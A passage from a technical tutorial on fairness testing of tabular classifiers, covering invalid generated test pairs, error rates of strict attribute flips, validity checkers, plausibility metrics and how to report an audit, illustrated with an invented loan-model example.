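Yu, Carreon and colleagues (2024) measured these errors most directly, using the tool they describe in *FairLay-ML* to find out how often a strict flip gives the wrong answer. The tool tests models and lets the user pick a generated pair, see which columns influenced the decision, change any of them and run the model again.

They generated test cases for sex discrimination on the Adult dataset and picked 100 uniformly at random. They judged by hand whether each case was natural and adjusted the other columns where the new sex required it. A false positive was a case where changing only the sex column changed the decision but the adjusted copy did not. A false negative was a case where only the adjusted copy changed the decision. The false-positive rate was 20.4 percent and the false-negative rate was 27.5 percent.

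Yu and colleagues give only percentages, but just one split of 100 cases into whole numbers produces both rates. The counts in this table are inferred from it:

| | Discriminatory after adjustment | Benign after adjustment | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict flip changes the decision | 37 | 10 | 47 |
| Strict flip does not change it | 14 | 39 | 53 |
| Total | 51 | 49 | 100 |

Their example of a false positive is a Black man who works 80 hours a week as a cleaner, with his relationship listed as Husband and his country unknown. The model predicted that he earned more than $50,000, but changed its prediction when his sex was changed to Female. When Husband was also changed to Wife, the prediction went back to more than $50,000. The points model described earlier behaves the same way, though the cleaner's record alone doesn't show how the model in their example reached its predictions.

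The strict flip was wrong in 24 of the 100 cases, yet it flagged 47 cases, close to the adjusted test's 51. Its false alarms and misses nearly cancelled out, so comparing only the totals would make it look almost right. These errors matter most to an auditor who investigates individual cases, because about a fifth of the flagged cases were false alarms and about a quarter of the cleared ones were misses.

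With so few cases, the rates are uncertain. The 95 percent confidence interval is 11.5 to 33.6 percent for false positives and 17.1 to 40.9 percent for false negatives. The audit also can't show that false negatives are more common than false positives. If the two were equally likely, 24 errors would split at least as unevenly as 14 to 10 more than half the time.

The share of false alarms among flagged cases depends heavily on how common discrimination is. About half of the cases in this sample were discriminatory after adjustment, which is very high. If the same error rates applied to a model that discriminates in 5 percent of cases, the strict flip would flag about 23 percent of cases, and 84 percent of those would be false alarms. The error rates might well differ for such a model, but the calculation shows how a modest false-positive rate can produce mostly false alarms when discrimination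 is rare.

The results also call for caution because the audit covers one dataset and one protected attribute, and Yu and colleagues relied on their own judgment of what was natural. Their definition also favours adjustment because it treats the adjusted copy as correct, so every disagreement counts against the strict flip. A tester who wants to know whether the model uses the sex column directly would call the cleaner a true positive, because changing that column alone changed the prediction.

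Yu and colleagues also asked 17 students at the University of Texas at El Paso to build copies themselves. Each student started with a man who had a favourable decision, changed his sex to Female, and could then change up to seven columns to find a realistic woman with an unfavourable decision. Nine students succeeded, with two to seven changes. Other students then gave 12 ratings of these copies. In all 12, the rater thought the copy could exist in the real world, but in six, the rater thought it was too different from the original, for example because the level of education differed.

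The students agreed more easily on whether a person could exist than on whether two people were comparable. Even on the first question, some thought that a separated person could still be listed as a husband or wife, a question that a codebook could settle. Most students also tried changing race to Black, expecting it to affect the outcome. Since those copies differ in race as well as sex, the survey is better evidence about human judgment than about the model.

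### Evidence from other tools

In *Toward Individual Fairness Testing with Data Validity*, Kitamura, Amasaki and colleagues (2024) propose IFT-V, a framework that makes validity part of the test. Their preliminary evaluation suggests that many of the discriminatory instances that leading algorithms find may be invalid. They conclude that researchers should consider whether these instances are valid, not just try to find them. The abstract supports the existence of the problem, but it gives no percentage to show how large it is. Kitamura is leading a follow-up project until March 2028, according to *Fairness Testing with Data Plausibility*, an entry in KAKEN, a Japanese database of research grants.

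Some tool builders acknowledge this problem. In *Information-Theoretic Testing and Debugging of Fairness Defects in Deep Neural Networks*, Monjezi, Tan and colleagues (2023) present DICE, which measures how strongly a model's output depends on the protected attributes. DICE copies a row for every combination of protected values and groups the copies that get nearly the same output. One of its two scores is log₂ k bits, where k is the number of groups. DICE keeps ages within a valid range, but they say that some copies may still be unrealistic and lead to false positives. They suggest adding rules such as a minimum age for married people. They also warn that DICE can miss discriminatory inputs, as can any test that runs a limited number of rows.

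Their example of two sexes, two races and four age groups gives 16 copies of each row and a maximum score of 4 bits. Suppose the row describes a married person, and the youngest age group is too young to marry. Four of the 16 copies are then impossible. If the 12 possible copies all get the same output and the four impossible ones each get a different one, there are five groups and the score is log₂ 5, or 2.3 bits, which is more than half the maximum. Without the impossible copies the score would be 0, because the model treats this person identically at every possible combination of age, sex and race.

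Scores like this can help a tester decide what to check first. In one hour on the census data, DICE produced 230,593 test cases, and only six reached the maximum score of 5.3 bits. The claim that the model's worst behaviour is that severe depends on those six rows, which a person could easily check by hand.

Akash, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Discrimination Clusters*, report the same limitation in a newer tool, HyFair, which also tries every combination of protected values. They reduce the number of impossible copies with a few rules of thumb, such as that a married woman cannot be listed as a husband. More generally, *Software Fairness Testing in Practice* (2025) lists unrealistic tests and false positives among the difficulties of changing sensitive attributes.

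### Why worst-case measures are more fragile

A few invalid rows may barely change an average, but an estimate of the worst case may depend entirely on them. In *Fairness Testing through Extreme Value Theory*, Monjezi, Kreinovich and colleagues (2025) measured how much the probability of a favourable outcome rises when a person's race changes. They used 25,658 generated cases for White people and 3,076 for Black people to test a neural network trained on the Adult dataset. The average effects were small. Changing race lowered the probability by 0.04 for White people and raised it by 0.03 for Black people. They then fitted a distribution to the largest rises in each group and used it to predict the largest rise in the next 1,000 decisions, which was 0.14 for White people and 0.42 for Black people.

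It is worth looking beyond averages, because a model with a small average effect can still treat some people very differently. But the predictions are based on only the 50 largest rises in each group, which for Black people are 1.6 percent of the cases. If just that share of cases were invalid and the model's output on them was erratic, they could account for all 50.

Monjezi and colleagues reduce this risk by generating rows with models that learn realistic combinations of values, instead of drawing each column at random. This should remove many impossible rows, but not all. Only 50 rows per group determine the result, so checking them against the codebook would take little time and make the prediction much more convincing.

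### Can an impossible row reveal a real defect?

Some researchers would object that an invalid pair still shows a problem with the model. If changing only sex changes the decision, the model has used sex, even if the row is invalid. Akash and colleagues formalize this view in the HyFair paper. They describe individual fairness as a global property, meaning that any two inputs that differ only in protected attributes must get similar outputs, anywhere in the input space. Under that definition, a violation involving a female husband counts as much as any other. But they also have a rule against female husbands, so they don't apply the definition to every combination in practice.

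The objection is right when the deployed system accepts such rows, as with the form that makes one woman in a same-sex marriage list herself as the husband. The system uses that row to make a real decision about her, so the tester should remove the rule that excluded it.

Even then, the row should be weighted by how often it occurs in real data. Suppose that 0.5 percent of a lender's real applications contain a combination that made up 30 percent of the test. With model A's rates, the overall rate would be 0.995 × 5% + 0.005 × 40%, or about 5.2 percent, rather than the reported 15.5 percent. The tester should also report the 40 percent separately, because it describes how the lender treats a small group of real people who barely affect the overall rate.

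The objection is also right when the purpose is debugging. In the points model, the false alarm about the married man reveals that the model gives a point for being male. For married people, the extra point for Wife cancels this advantage, but single people may have nothing to cancel it. If being single is worth 1 point, a single man scores 2 and is approved, while a single woman scores 1 and is refused. The developer can treat the invalid pair as a lead and look for a valid pair that shows the same defect. A valid pair would be much stronger evidence than the invalid one. If a thorough search finds none, the defect may affect only invalid inputs.

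The objection fails when the goal is to estimate how often a model harms people. The denominator of that estimate should contain only possible applicants, in roughly the proportions in which they apply. Invalid pairs don't belong in it, even if they clearly show that the model uses sex. Xiao and colleagues were concerned with this kind of estimate when they warned that unnatural rows may fail to reveal a model's actual fairness. Comparing two models requires the same denominator, as the reversed ranking of models A and B shows.

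The objection also doesn't cover missed violations. Invalid pairs that get matching decisions can hide discrimination, so a tester who keeps them to be thorough may make the model look fairer than it is.

### Retraining on invalid pairs

Many testers use discriminatory rows to repair the model as well as to measure its fairness. Xiao and colleagues describe the usual procedure, in which testers add the discriminatory rows found by the search to the training data. Udeshi and colleagues report that retraining on inputs generated by Aequitas improved fairness by up to 94 percent.

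Such figures are hard to interpret if the rows before and after retraining come from the same mixture of valid and invalid pairs. Suppose retraining removes all discrimination from model A's invalid pairs but doesn't affect the valid ones. The reported rate falls from 15.5 percent to 0.7 × 5 percent = 3.5 percent, an apparent improvement of 77 percent, although the rate for valid pairs is still 5 percent. Even if the rate for valid pairs rose to 8 percent, making the model less fair, the reported rate would be 5.6 percent, an apparent improvement of 64 percent.

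Retraining on invalid pairs can also create discrimination. In the points model, the simplest way to give a male husband and a female husband the same decision is to remove the point for being male. If the other points stay the same, both score 1 and are refused, so the strict flip no longer shows a violation. But a wife still scores 2, so the model now approves wives and refuses husbands, though it used to treat them equally. Training on real records at the same time would probably correct some of this, since those records show husbands being approved, but the result would depend on how many invalid rows the tester added.

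Invalid rows are also hard to label for retraining. Each row needs a label, such as an income above or below $50,000, but no real person could match an invalid row, so the tester has to copy a label from another row or make one up.

Results from HyFair suggest that retraining is unreliable even when the tester excludes some of the impossible rows. Akash and colleagues retrained neural networks on discriminatory rows and searched them again. The share of search steps that found a discriminatory row fell in 12 of the 18 networks with results but rose in the other six. They also counted how many clearly different outputs a single person could get when only the protected attributes changed. After retraining, discrimination in one network trained on bank marketing data was harder to find but more severe in the worst case. The share of successful search steps fell from 16 to 2.6 percent, while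 the largest number of different outputs for one person rose from six to nine.

Other repair methods have a similar problem. In their work on extreme values, Monjezi and colleagues applied a method that adjusts training to reduce differences between groups. On Adult, it reduced the average odds difference, a measure of how much error rates differ between groups, from 0.05 to 0.02. But the predicted largest effect of changing race in the next 2,000 decisions rose from 0.16 to 0.95 for White people and from 0.47 to 0.81 for Black people. Across their experiments, methods that target average fairness made the worst case significantly worse 35 percent of the time. The method used on Adult did not train on invalid pairs, so a repair can improve one measure and worsen another even without them.

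As an alternative to retraining, HyFair uses a set of rules to stop the model from giving an output for the kinds of row where it discriminates most. In 67 percent of cases, these rules were the most effective way to reduce the largest number of different outputs. But they can cover many ordinary people. One published rule applies to people who work up to 64 hours a week, have no more than $11,000 in capital gains and are not living with a civilian spouse, and it also sets conditions on employment type and country. If the discriminatory rows behind a rule like this were invalid, the lender would refuse to give real applicants an automated decision because of how the model treated people who could not exist. Before using such a rule, a tester should check that valid rows alone would have produced it.

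## Checking and reporting a set of generated inputs

A regulator or a bank's risk team often has to accept or reject a fairness test that someone else ran. The reviewer needs the generated pairs (including the rejected ones), the model's decision on every row, and the checker, the program that decides whether a row is valid. The reviewer should test the checker first, because every later figure depends on it.

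### Testing the checker

The simplest test is to check real rows that the tester held back when setting limits and mining rules. Nearly all of them should pass. If many fail, the rules are probably too strict, as with the mined rule set that rejected about 15 percent of real people in the Adult dataset.

A checker that accepts everything would also pass this test, so the reviewer needs bad rows too. The reviewer can easily make them by shuffling each column of the held-out rows independently. Each column keeps the same values, so the number of atomic violations should not change. Shuffling breaks the links between columns, so many rows should fail the cross-feature constraints. For a rule that matches two columns one to one, a shuffled row passes by chance with probability Σp², where p is the share of rows with each value. If four education levels cover 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent of rows,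 that probability is 0.16 + 0.09 + 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.30, so about 70 percent of the shuffled rows should fail.

Shuffling tests the rules together, so one missing rule can go unnoticed. The altered rows that Zhao and colleagues used avoid this because each breaks only the intended rule. A reviewer can make a few dozen such rows per rule by changing a single value in valid real rows. Testing with these rows also catches rules that don't run. In Zhao and colleagues' evaluation, a rule with faulty code never flagged a row, and a checker that works the same way would silently ignore a rule with a misspelled column name.

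These tests cannot detect violations of unwritten rules, so "zero violations" means only that no row broke a rule the checker could apply.

### Which real people the checker rejects

For each protected group, the reviewer should calculate the share of held-out real rows that pass, because the overall share can hide a large difference between groups. *Picket* (2020) measured this difference for four outlier detectors, programs that flag unusual rows. It added random errors to 20 percent of the rows in Adult, then removed the 20 percent that each detector scored as most unusual. With an isolation forest, which flags rows that a few random splits can separate from the rest, the share of error-free rows kept was 44.5 percentage points lower for racial minorities than for the majority. For the other three detectors, the gap was between 2.6 and 5.2 points.

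About 85 percent of people in the Adult training file are White. A filter that kept 95 percent of their rows and only 50 percent of everyone else's would still keep 88 percent overall, which might look acceptable. In *Automated Data Cleaning Can Hurt Fairness in Machine Learning-based Decision Making*, Guha, Arif Khan and colleagues broke down the rows flagged by common error detectors by sex, race and age.

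Estimating how often the checker rejects rows from a small group requires many held-out rows from that group. If all 40 held-out rows from a group pass, the 95 percent confidence interval for the group's rejection rate still extends to about 9 percent.

### Checking rows and pairs

The reviewer can now run the checker on the generated inputs, starting with the column limits. The checker should use the rows the model received, converted back to their original units and categories, rather than a spreadsheet supplied with the report, because someone may have rounded or repaired the spreadsheet's values after running the model.

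The limits for each column should come from the schema. *Beyond Marginals* (Gupta, Dey and Dwivedi, 2026) describes SynEval, a framework for evaluating synthetic data that instead counts values outside the minimum and maximum in the real data. That check would miss an age of 42.7, although ages should be whole numbers, and a country code of 60 in the version of Adult where the codes are 0 to 39 and 100.

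For linked rules, the reviewer needs the number of violations of each rule and a summary of the whole set. *A Comprehensive Survey of Synthetic Tabular Data Generation* (2025) lists three common summaries. Suppose 300 of 1,000 rows each break one of ten rules. The table compares a case where all 300 rows break the same rule with one where the violations are spread evenly across the ten rules.

| Measure | What it counts | Same rule | All ten rules |
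|---|---|---|---|
| Constraint violation rate | rows that break at least one rule | 30% | 30% |
| Constraint violation coverage | rules that at least one row breaks | 10% | 100% |
| Sample-wise violation coverage | broken rules, out of all combinations of row and rule | 3% | 3% |

The violation rate matters most here, because a row that breaks even one rule is invalid. Reporting only the 3 percent makes the problem look ten times smaller than it is. The coverage figure helps find the cause, since a single broken rule is usually easier to fix than ten.

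Some rules apply to only a few rows. If a rule about widows covers 20 of the 1,000 rows and 10 of them break it, the violation rate is 1 percent of all rows but 50 percent of the rows the rule covers. The report should give both numbers.

The next check is the share of values exactly on a bound. A much higher share than in the real data suggests clipping.

Duplicates can inflate a count when rounding makes different rows identical or a search reaches the same row repeatedly. Du and Chen also count both rows of a discriminatory pair, so two pairs give four discriminatory instances. The reviewer should find out which unit the report uses and count each pair once. Near-duplicates are harder to deal with. If a search made 1,000 pairs by slightly changing 50 original rows, those pairs contain much less information than 1,000 independent pairs, and the usual margin of error will be too small.

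A pair is valid only if both of its rows are valid. If 10 percent of the originals and 10 percent of the copies fail, between 10 and 20 percent of the pairs are invalid, depending on how often both rows of a pair fail. The reviewer should also confirm that the two rows differ only in the intended columns, and rerun the model on a sample to see whether it gives the recorded decisions.

### What plausibility measures miss

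Rows that pass these checks may still not resemble the real population. *A Survey on Deep Learning Approaches for Tabular Data Generation* (2025) treats following the rules and resembling real data as separate requirements, and a report should cover them separately. Three measures of similarity are common.

**Average nearest-neighbour distance.** For each generated row gᵢ, the tester finds the closest real row xⱼ, then averages the distances over all m generated rows:

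A = (1/m) Σᵢ minⱼ d(gᵢ, xⱼ)

A low average distance to the nearest real row means that the generated rows are close to real ones. But a contradiction in one column barely changes the distance, so a female Husband can be very close to a real man, while an unusual real person may be much further from everyone else. The average needs a baseline, such as the same calculation for held-out real rows. A lower value isn't always better, because exact copies of real rows would score 0. SynEval uses this distance to look for privacy leaks, so a very small distance counts as a failure there.

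**The Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic.** This compares one numeric column at a time. If F(x) is the share of values at or below x, the statistic is the largest gap between the real and generated shares:

D = maxₓ |F_real(x) − F_gen(x)|

If 30 percent of real applicants and 50 percent of generated ones are aged 30 or under, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic D is at least 0.2. SynEval's limit for D is c√(2/n), kept between 0.05 and 0.30, where n is the sample size and c depends on the confidence level. With 1,000 rows and the usual c of 1.36, the limit is 0.061. For categorical columns, testers often use total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between each category's real and generated shares. Neither measure captures how the columns relate to each other.

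**Differences in correlations.** The tester calculates the correlation between each pair of numeric columns in the real data and again in the generated data, then takes the difference. SynEval allows a difference of up to 0.15. This check detects a lost link between, say, age and income, but it can miss a curved relationship or a violation of an exact rule. It also leaves out categorical columns. In an example by Gupta and colleagues, engineers earn $120,000 to $200,000 and administrators earn $50,000 to $90,000, but a generator gives both groups the same salaries. SynEval checks for this error by comparing salaries within each department.

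A data set can do well on all three measures even if every row is impossible:

| Real rows | Generated rows |
|---|---|
| HS-grad, 9 | HS-grad, 10 |
| Some-college, 10 | Some-college, 9 |
| Bachelors, 13 | Bachelors, 14 |
| Masters, 14 | Masters, 13 |

Each column contains exactly the same values in the generated data as in the real data, so the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic and the total variation distance are 0. Each generated row differs from a real row by only one step in education-num. If the tester replaces each education level with its correct code, the correlation between the columns is 1 in the real rows and 15/17, or 0.88, in the generated ones. The difference of 0.12 is within SynEval's limit.

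This also happens with real generators. In Zhao and colleagues' results on New York taxi trip data, the diffusion model TabDDPM had an average column similarity of 0.982 out of 1, although every row it generated broke at least one equation. After they repaired all the rows, the similarity was still 0.982. Long, Xu and Brintrup (2025) also warn in *Evaluating Inter-Column Logical Relationships in Synthetic Tabular Data Generation* that current evaluations often overlook logical links between columns.

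Combined scores are even harder to interpret. The naturalness score that Xiao and colleagues use is an average over columns and pairs of columns, so LIMI's 81 percent on Adult doesn't mean 81 percent of its rows were plausible. They also calculate it only for discriminatory rows, which need not resemble the population. If a model discriminates mainly against older people, the people in those rows should be older than average. It is better to measure plausibility on all the generated rows, before looking at the model's decisions.

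### Why a search count is not a rate

A guided search concentrates on inputs likely to yield discriminatory pairs, so the number it finds depends heavily on the tool. In Xiao and colleagues' one-hour comparison on Adult, seven tools testing the same model found between 1,806 and 86,065 discriminatory rows for sex.

The counts can also rank protected attributes in the wrong order. On a 600-row credit dataset, ExpGA, a search tool that uses a genetic algorithm, found 158,687 discriminatory rows for sex and 43,202 for age. Yet changing sex altered the decision for only 15.5 percent of the real rows, while changing age altered it for 42.2 percent.

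Dividing the count by the number of rows tested doesn't solve this. Aequitas's rate of up to 70 percent, for example, reflects where the tool searched. Li, Park and Dao Duc (2026), in *Wasserstein Projection Distance for Fairness Testing of Regression Models*, note that methods of this kind typically report that discriminatory instances exist, without measuring the statistical significance of differences between groups. A search is still useful for debugging, and a single valid pair proves that a model can discriminate.

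To estimate how common discrimination is, the tester has to choose the rows without regard to the model's decisions. The best source is a random sample of recent applications. Akash and colleagues similarly start from every row in the original data.

If there are too few real applications, the tester can draw rows from a model of the applicant population. *Probabilistic Verification of Fairness Properties via Concentration* (2018) compares hiring rates for men and women this way, drawing random people from a population model until the estimate is precise enough. The accuracy of the result depends on how well the model matches the population. Drawing values at random from the schema is a poor alternative. For race in the Adult dataset, Xiao and colleagues found a rate of 7.1 percent among randomly sampled rows and 16.3 percent among real ones.

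A tester can include more people from a small group to get a more precise estimate for it. The overall rate should then weight each group by its real share of applicants.

### A worked report

The figures in this example are invented. An auditor tests a bank's loan model for sex discrimination. They fit a generator to last year's applications and independently draw 4,000 applicants from it, 2,400 men and 1,600 women, in the same proportions as the real applicants. They then change the sex in each row and, where necessary, the relationship title.

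The auditor reports the results at four levels of strictness. The plausibility level keeps a pair only if its original row is within a maximum distance of a real row. The auditor sets this distance so that 99 percent of held-out real rows would pass.

| Level | Pairs kept | Discriminatory | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All generated pairs | 4,000 | 480 | 12.0% | 11.0–13.0% |
| Within column limits | 3,800 | 418 | 11.0% | 10.0–12.0% |
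| Also satisfying linked rules | 3,000 | 180 | 6.0% | 5.2–6.9% |
| Also plausible | 2,700 | 135 | 5.0% | 4.2–5.9% |

The same results by the sex of the original applicant are:

| Level | Men: discriminatory / kept | Men: rate and interval | Women: discriminatory / kept | Women: rate and interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All generated pairs | 240 / 2,400 | 10.0% (8.9–11.3%) | 240 / 1,600 | 15.0% (13.3–16.8%) |
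| Within column limits | 205 / 2,280 | 9.0% (7.9–10.2%) | 213 / 1,520 | 14.0% (12.4–15.8%) |
| Also satisfying linked rules | 72 / 1,800 | 4.0% (3.2–5.0%) | 108 / 1,200 | 9.0% (7.5–10.8%) |
| Also plausible | 68 / 1,710 | 4.0% (3.1–5.0%) | 67 / 990 | 6.8% (5.4–8.5%) |

A fairness estimate can change from one sample to the next, which is why *Confidence Intervals for Testing Disparate Impact in Fair Learning* (2018) recommends giving an interval. The ones here are Wilson intervals, which also work for small counts. For a share p among n pairs, with z = 1.96, the limits are:

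(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

The interval accounts only for random sampling error, not for errors caused by a missing rule or by a generator whose outputs poorly match the applicants.

The linked rules cut the rate of discriminatory pairs from 11 to 6 percent because 238 of the 800 pairs they removed, or 30 percent, were discriminatory. If the rules are sound, the removed pairs were impossible and had inflated the rate. Comparing removed pairs with kept ones is clearer than checking whether the intervals at two levels overlap, because the levels share most of their pairs.

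The fall from 6 to 5 percent warrants more suspicion. The plausibility filter removed 90 pairs based on men, of which 4 were discriminatory, and 210 based on women, of which 41 were. If the two groups are weighted by their original shares, the rate after filtering is 5.1 percent, so nearly all of the fall comes from a lower rate among the pairs based on women.

The held-out real rows help to explain this. Suppose the filter rejects 1 percent of them overall, as planned, but 0.4 percent of the men (12 of 3,000) and 1.9 percent of the women (38 of 2,000). The filter may be removing unusual women who really do apply for loans, and the model seems to treat such women worst. The auditor should therefore use 6 percent as the main result and describe the 210 removed pairs separately.

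If the rate of discriminatory pairs rises after invalid pairs are removed, the invalid pairs made the model look less discriminatory than it is. For example, suppose 30 of 1,000 pairs are discriminatory and 500 of the others describe 12-year-olds, whom the model always refuses. Removing those 500 pairs raises the rate from 3 to 6 percent.

If the rate stays roughly level after the checker removes pairs, the removed pairs had about the same rate as the others, so the result doesn't depend much on that set of rules. But a checker that rejected rows at random would also leave the rate roughly level, so this is reassuring only if the checker passed its own tests. The overall rate can also stay level because a rise in one group cancels out a fall in another.

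The report should also show which version of the applicant did worse. If the model refused the female version in 150 of the 180 discriminatory pairs and the male version in 30, it mostly favours men. A split of 90 to 90 would suggest that the model is erratic and favours neither sex overall, although it could still be biased in opposite directions for different kinds of applicant.

### Human review

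People can spot contradictions that no rule covers, but they also reject valid records that seem unusual. In *The Human Factor in Data Cleaning*, AbdElazim, Islam and Milani (2026) asked 51 people, mostly in technical jobs, to find errors in small tables modelled on Canadian census data. In one task, 31 participants flagged at least one of two unusual but valid records, usually with high confidence. In another, 29 flagged valid records that differed only in formatting, such as "BACHELORS" in capitals or an income without a dollar sign.

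The participants could also revise their answers after seeing which records an expert had flagged. Of the 46 who changed at least one answer, 31 moved towards the expert's view. More senior participants were no less prone to most of these errors.

These results suggest a few precautions. The tester should format all rows identically and hide the checker's output until each reviewer has answered alone. Reviewers should have the codebook, and when they reject a row, they should name the conflicting values and explain why those values can't occur together. The sample should also include some real rows that aren't marked as real, so that the tester can measure how often each reviewer rejects them.

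For the invented loan test, reviewers could examine 100 random pairs from the 3,000 that satisfied the linked rules. Even if they find no invalid pairs, the true share of invalid pairs could still be as high as 3.7 percent, or 111 pairs. Because that is large compared with the 180 discriminatory pairs, reviewers should also examine a separate random sample of those 180. They should examine some rejected pairs too, in case the checker is excluding people who could exist.

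### What others need to repeat the test

A complete record contains:

- **The schema**, with its date and the source of each limit.
- **The linked rules**, with the source of each rule and the share of held-out real rows it rejects in each group.
- **The sampling method**, including the data, the generator's version and settings, and the random seed.
- **The model**, including its version, its preprocessing and the threshold for a favourable decision.
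- **Every generated pair**, with both decisions, any repairs and the columns that differ.
- **The rejected rows**, with the rule that each one broke.
- **The checks**, including the tests of the checker and the reviewers' instructions and answers.

Zhao and colleagues' format works well for the rules. Each rule has a unique identifier, a plain description, a list of the columns involved and a version that a computer can run. Only the runnable version affects the result, so a reviewer should check that it matches the description.

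The seed lets someone else generate the same rows, but software updates can change the output, so the tester should save the rows as well. Some generated rows may be exact copies of real people's records, and the tester should check for these before sharing the file.

Testers are most likely to leave out the rejected rows, but a reviewer who disagrees with a rule needs those rows to recalculate the rate without that rule. If the tester can't supply them, the reviewer should ask for a new run before accepting the result.
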